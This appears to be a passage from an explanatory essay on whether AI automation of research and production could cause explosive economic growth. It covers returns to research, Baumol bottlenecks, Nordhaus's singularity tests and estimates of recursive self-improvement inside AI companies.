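Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The power λ (lambda) measures how much faster ideas arrive when more people look for them at once. It is below 1 if those people duplicate one another's work. The power φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

Long-run growth depends on the ratio r = λ/φ, the return to research. If r is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 2 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent.

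If machines do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research effort rises in proportion to technology. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of technology takes a year.

| Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
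|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.32 | 4.4 years | 19 years | 83 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into about three and a half years. The bottom row uses an estimate for the whole American economy, based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper measured research productivity, the amount of growth produced by a given research effort. Its main result, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), is that research productivity halves every 13 years. The United States must therefore double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate. After 65 years, it takes 32 researchers to add as much to growth as one did at the start.

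The figure of 0.32 comes from the same paper by way of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). It fits the 13-year halving well. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by 5.3 per cent a year, and 0.32 times that is 1.7 per cent, a little below the long-run growth of American income per person.

This work does not settle the matter, though sceptics often cite it as if it did. It suggests that automated research would fizzle out if it had to rely on its own results and all technology behaved like the American average. But research effort has grown slowly because people take decades to raise and train. If machines could double that effort every year, the same low return would still let technology improve by about 25 per cent a year. The economy would have to pay for all those machines, though, so the outcome also depends on what machines do outside research.

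### When machines do the other work too

Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI can replace people at every task. Output is then

Y = A × K^b

where K is all capital, including AI workers, and b measures how much output rises when there is more capital. The economy invests part of its output in capital and part in research. Growth accelerates if r + b is above 1.

Hanson's model of machine labour shows that a fairly small difference in the return to research can determine whether growth explodes. The model's powers on labour, computers and other capital add up to 0.77, and he assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate. If research with a return of 0.32 replaces the fixed rate, the sum is 1.09. Doubling both kinds of investment then eventually multiplies output by 2^1.09, or 2.13, so each round of growth makes the next one larger. If the return to research were only 0.2,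 the sum would be 0.97, the same doubling would multiply output by 1.96, and growth would gradually slow.

Many economists would put b closer to 1 than Hanson did, because a second set of identical factories, power stations and workers should produce about as much as the first. The main exceptions are land and natural resources, which nobody can simply duplicate. With a return of 0.32, growth accelerates for any b above 0.68.

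But an economy that only just met the condition would accelerate very slowly. If the sum is 1.09 and doubling research effort doubles the rate of new ideas, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 6 per cent. Output would have to grow roughly 4,000-fold before the growth rate doubled. With b at 1, it would have to grow about 17-fold. Meeting the condition therefore means that growth would accelerate, but an economy could meet it for a long time without growing by 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

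Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that once AI can replace workers, such growth could come sooner, without further improvement in technology. They use an estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware with that much computing power cost about $15,000 in 2023. If it could do an average American worker's job, an economy that saved a fifth of its output, as many countries do, could add such machines fast enough to grow by more than 30 per cent a year.

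The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 20 times as high, which raises the cost to $300,000 a worker. At that price, no saving rate is high enough in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, because even an economy that saved everything could afford only $150,000 a worker. Falling hardware prices might close a 20-fold gap in about a decade. The larger uncertainty is whether anyone can write software that does a person's whole job with so little computing power.

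Trammell and Korinek also find automated production more important than automated research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature. They conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, connects these models with the long acceleration that Roodman studied. He says the loop between output, people and ideas broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Since 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown fairly steadily, at about 2 per cent a year. AI workers could restore the loop, because extra output can always buy more of them. He adds that 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another speed-up.

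Most economists who have made forecasts for this century disagree. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. He gives some reasons to discount this. The experts rated their own expertise, on average, at only 6 out of 10, and the survey showed them growth since 1900 but not the earlier acceleration.

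Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, while ideas keep getting harder to find. The idea equation therefore supports opposite forecasts, depending on whether machines become researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They reached that estimate by weighing the arguments rather than calculating it from a model, and they warn against much confidence in it.

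### Research fields that speed each other up

A single number for the return to research leaves out how progress in one field helps research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models several fields together.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chip design raises that field's yearly gains by 0.6 per cent and the other field's by 0.5 per cent. If only one field improves, its yearly gains rise by a smaller percentage than its level, so its percentage growth falls. Someone who studied only software would therefore predict that growth will slow. But if both fields improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

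Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent of research in other fields, produces a singularity within six years.

The 5 per cent is surprisingly low, but it depends on the very large assumption that software research is fully automated. Nobody has done this, and the six years do not include the time it would take. The simulation's infinite output also calls for the same caution as Roodman's model, since a real economy would stop following the equation before output became infinite. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists point out that Anthropic and OpenAI openly plan to use their current models to develop the next ones.

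### The tasks that remain

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known argument against an explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines make some things cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on whatever is still hard to produce. Growth then depends on the tasks that machines do badly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is why televisions have become cheap while childcare has not. Aghion and his co-authors showed that this effect can keep growth steady even after machines take over nearly all production. It can also prevent an explosion when machines take over research.

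As in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, the tasks that people still do limit output. If people do a tenth of the tasks and every task is essential, output can be at most ten times what they could produce alone. But the limit doubles each time their share of the tasks halves, so for output to keep growing by 30 per cent a year, that share would have to halve about every 2.6 years.

Davidson and colleagues are right that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, but it may not. The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, or customers may prefer a person. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earned about $17.47 an hour in 2023, several times the average wage in India. Erdil and Besiroglu fairly object that critics seldom calculate how much such preferences would slow growth,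 but they can't say how fast the last tasks will disappear either.

The foundation's main objection is that explosive forecasts depend so much on one number, b, that they reflect the model more than the world. In the simplest models, where more capital is the only source of growth, output grows steadily if b is exactly 1. If b is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity.

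Steady growth is the knife-edge case, because it requires b to be exactly 1, while growth explodes at any higher value. Once research is included, growth accelerates at any b above 0.68. The foundation's stronger argument is about the return to research. It doubts that the return would stay at 0.32 as the number of AI workers multiplied, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Growth would then accelerate only if b were above 1, which copying factories can't achieve. Nobody has measured the return to research in an economy with billions of machine researchers.

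The foundation also thinks that increasing returns in one business may not produce increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria might use its profits to find better ways of making pizza until its customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, for which those ideas are little use. Davidson and colleagues partly address this objection, because their model includes the effect of progress in one field on progress in others as a quantity to estimate.

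Despite these doubts, the foundation expects an intelligence explosion and much faster progress in science. It rejects only the prediction of sustained economic growth of 30 per cent a year, so Good could be right about the intelligence explosion even without such growth.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic statistics for early signs of explosive growth. In his example, the number of workers stays constant and capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth still accelerates if firms can replace labour with capital easily enough, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper capital takes a growing share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but labour limits growth when it is below 1. With an elasticity of 1.25, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years.

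Wages also soar in this example because people remain useful alongside machines, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. In Hanson's model, machines can replace people completely, so wages collapse.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, derived six tests and applied them to the United States:

| What he measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
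|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100 per cent | Weakly passed |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Failed |
| Computers and software as a share of capital | Rising towards 100 per cent | Weakly passed |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computers | Failed |

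The economy therefore passed two tests and failed three, and the result of the other was unclear. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 per cent a year, and even the two positive trends would take about a century or more to produce such growth. In his example, growth becomes that fast when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. At the rate the share had risen since 2000, that would happen around 2100.

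In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson agreed that the data counted against this model, but noted that it was far from the only possible one. He praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

The tests are good at showing that an explosion has not started, but they may give little warning of one. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, whereas in Hanson's picture of the rising sea, machines might take over most jobs within a few years. Nordhaus's data also predate companies' wide use of language models. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests since, though world growth of about 3 per cent a year gives no sign of an approaching explosion.

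### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

An explosion that began inside a few AI companies would take time to appear in national statistics. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore apply the idea equation to AI research itself. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no extra people or chips, which requires

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

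They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This return is three times the figure for the American economy. For the last term, they use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines scores from many tests. Making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to the index. Progress would therefore keep accelerating on its own if each extra point increased research effort by at least 15 per cent.

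Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, which adds about 7 points. If each point increases research effort by 9 per cent, effort grows 1.9-fold. Effort would have to triple for the next tripling in efficiency to come as quickly, so progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. If each point increases effort by 20 per cent, effort grows 3.7-fold and the next tripling comes sooner.

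The lower figure is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI probably gave engineers little help. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

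Their average could hide a recent change, because AI probably helps research more now than it did at the start of the period. The table shows the estimate if all of the gain came in the last 8 points. It also includes a twofold gain, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey.

| Total gain in productivity | Per point if spread evenly | Per point if all in the last 8 points |
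|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% | 9% |
| Fourfold | 9% | 19% |

Only the bottom right figure is above 15 per cent, and it combines the most generous estimate of the gain with an extreme assumption about when the gain happened. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so even the average of 9 per cent would exceed it.

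Another method in the same paper gives a more cautious answer, based on the assumption that companies divide their research budgets sensibly. If they do, the share they spend on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. One extra point on the index seems to have about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. To reach the threshold, companies would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on running AI. The actual share is probably much lower, though no company publishes it.

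Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, each researcher would use about $150,000 worth a year. This is probably still a small part of OpenAI's research costs, since salaries are high and experiments need many chips. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model.

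The need for experiments could also stop the loop after a short burst. AI may quickly improve the parts of the work that are easy to check, then have to wait for results from the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's power, for example, perfecting it can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work, so research could accelerate with little effect on the economy.

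Two of them called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, but describes the evidence that an explosion could follow as preliminary. Even if AI research were automated, progress would still slow if the return were too low.

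### Companies measuring themselves

Most of the figures for AI's contribution come from the companies that build it, and they depend heavily on what each company counts. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's finding that code output per person had risen eightfold by 2026, twice the productivity gain its engineers claimed. More code does not always mean more progress. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers slower, though the tools were much weaker than today's.

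A comparison in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to testing judgement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. That is a real improvement, but Anthropic designed the comparison and tested its own model.

Even if AI takes over a large share of the work, research may speed up only a little. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only a third faster. To double the speed, AI would have to take over at least half of the work or make people faster at the rest.

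That may be why Epoch's index has kept rising at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Companies also added many more chips and researchers over that period, yet even with AI's growing help, progress has not yet visibly accelerated. AI may have helped prevent a slowdown, since the next improvements were probably harder to find.

### Results that would move each side

People who expect an explosion should become more doubtful if AI takes over nearly all the research and the index still rises by about 14 points a year. They should also change their minds if companies add many more AI researchers and find that most of them are waiting for chips. Their case for the whole economy would be weaker if AI did most office work for a decade and productivity grew no faster.

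Sceptics should become less confident if progress accelerates while companies hold their staff, chips and spending on data fixed. A shortage of chips or power might test this by accident. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the wider economy, the signs would be several years of rising productivity growth outside the computer industry and a rapid increase in capital's share of income.

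A company could get a clearer answer by giving randomly chosen research teams AI models of different ability and the same supply of chips. With models five points apart on Epoch's index, the teams using the better one should do about twice as much research if the 15 per cent threshold has been met, but only about one and a half times as much if the present estimate of 9 per cent is right. Outsiders would need to check the results, because the company would be measuring its own product.
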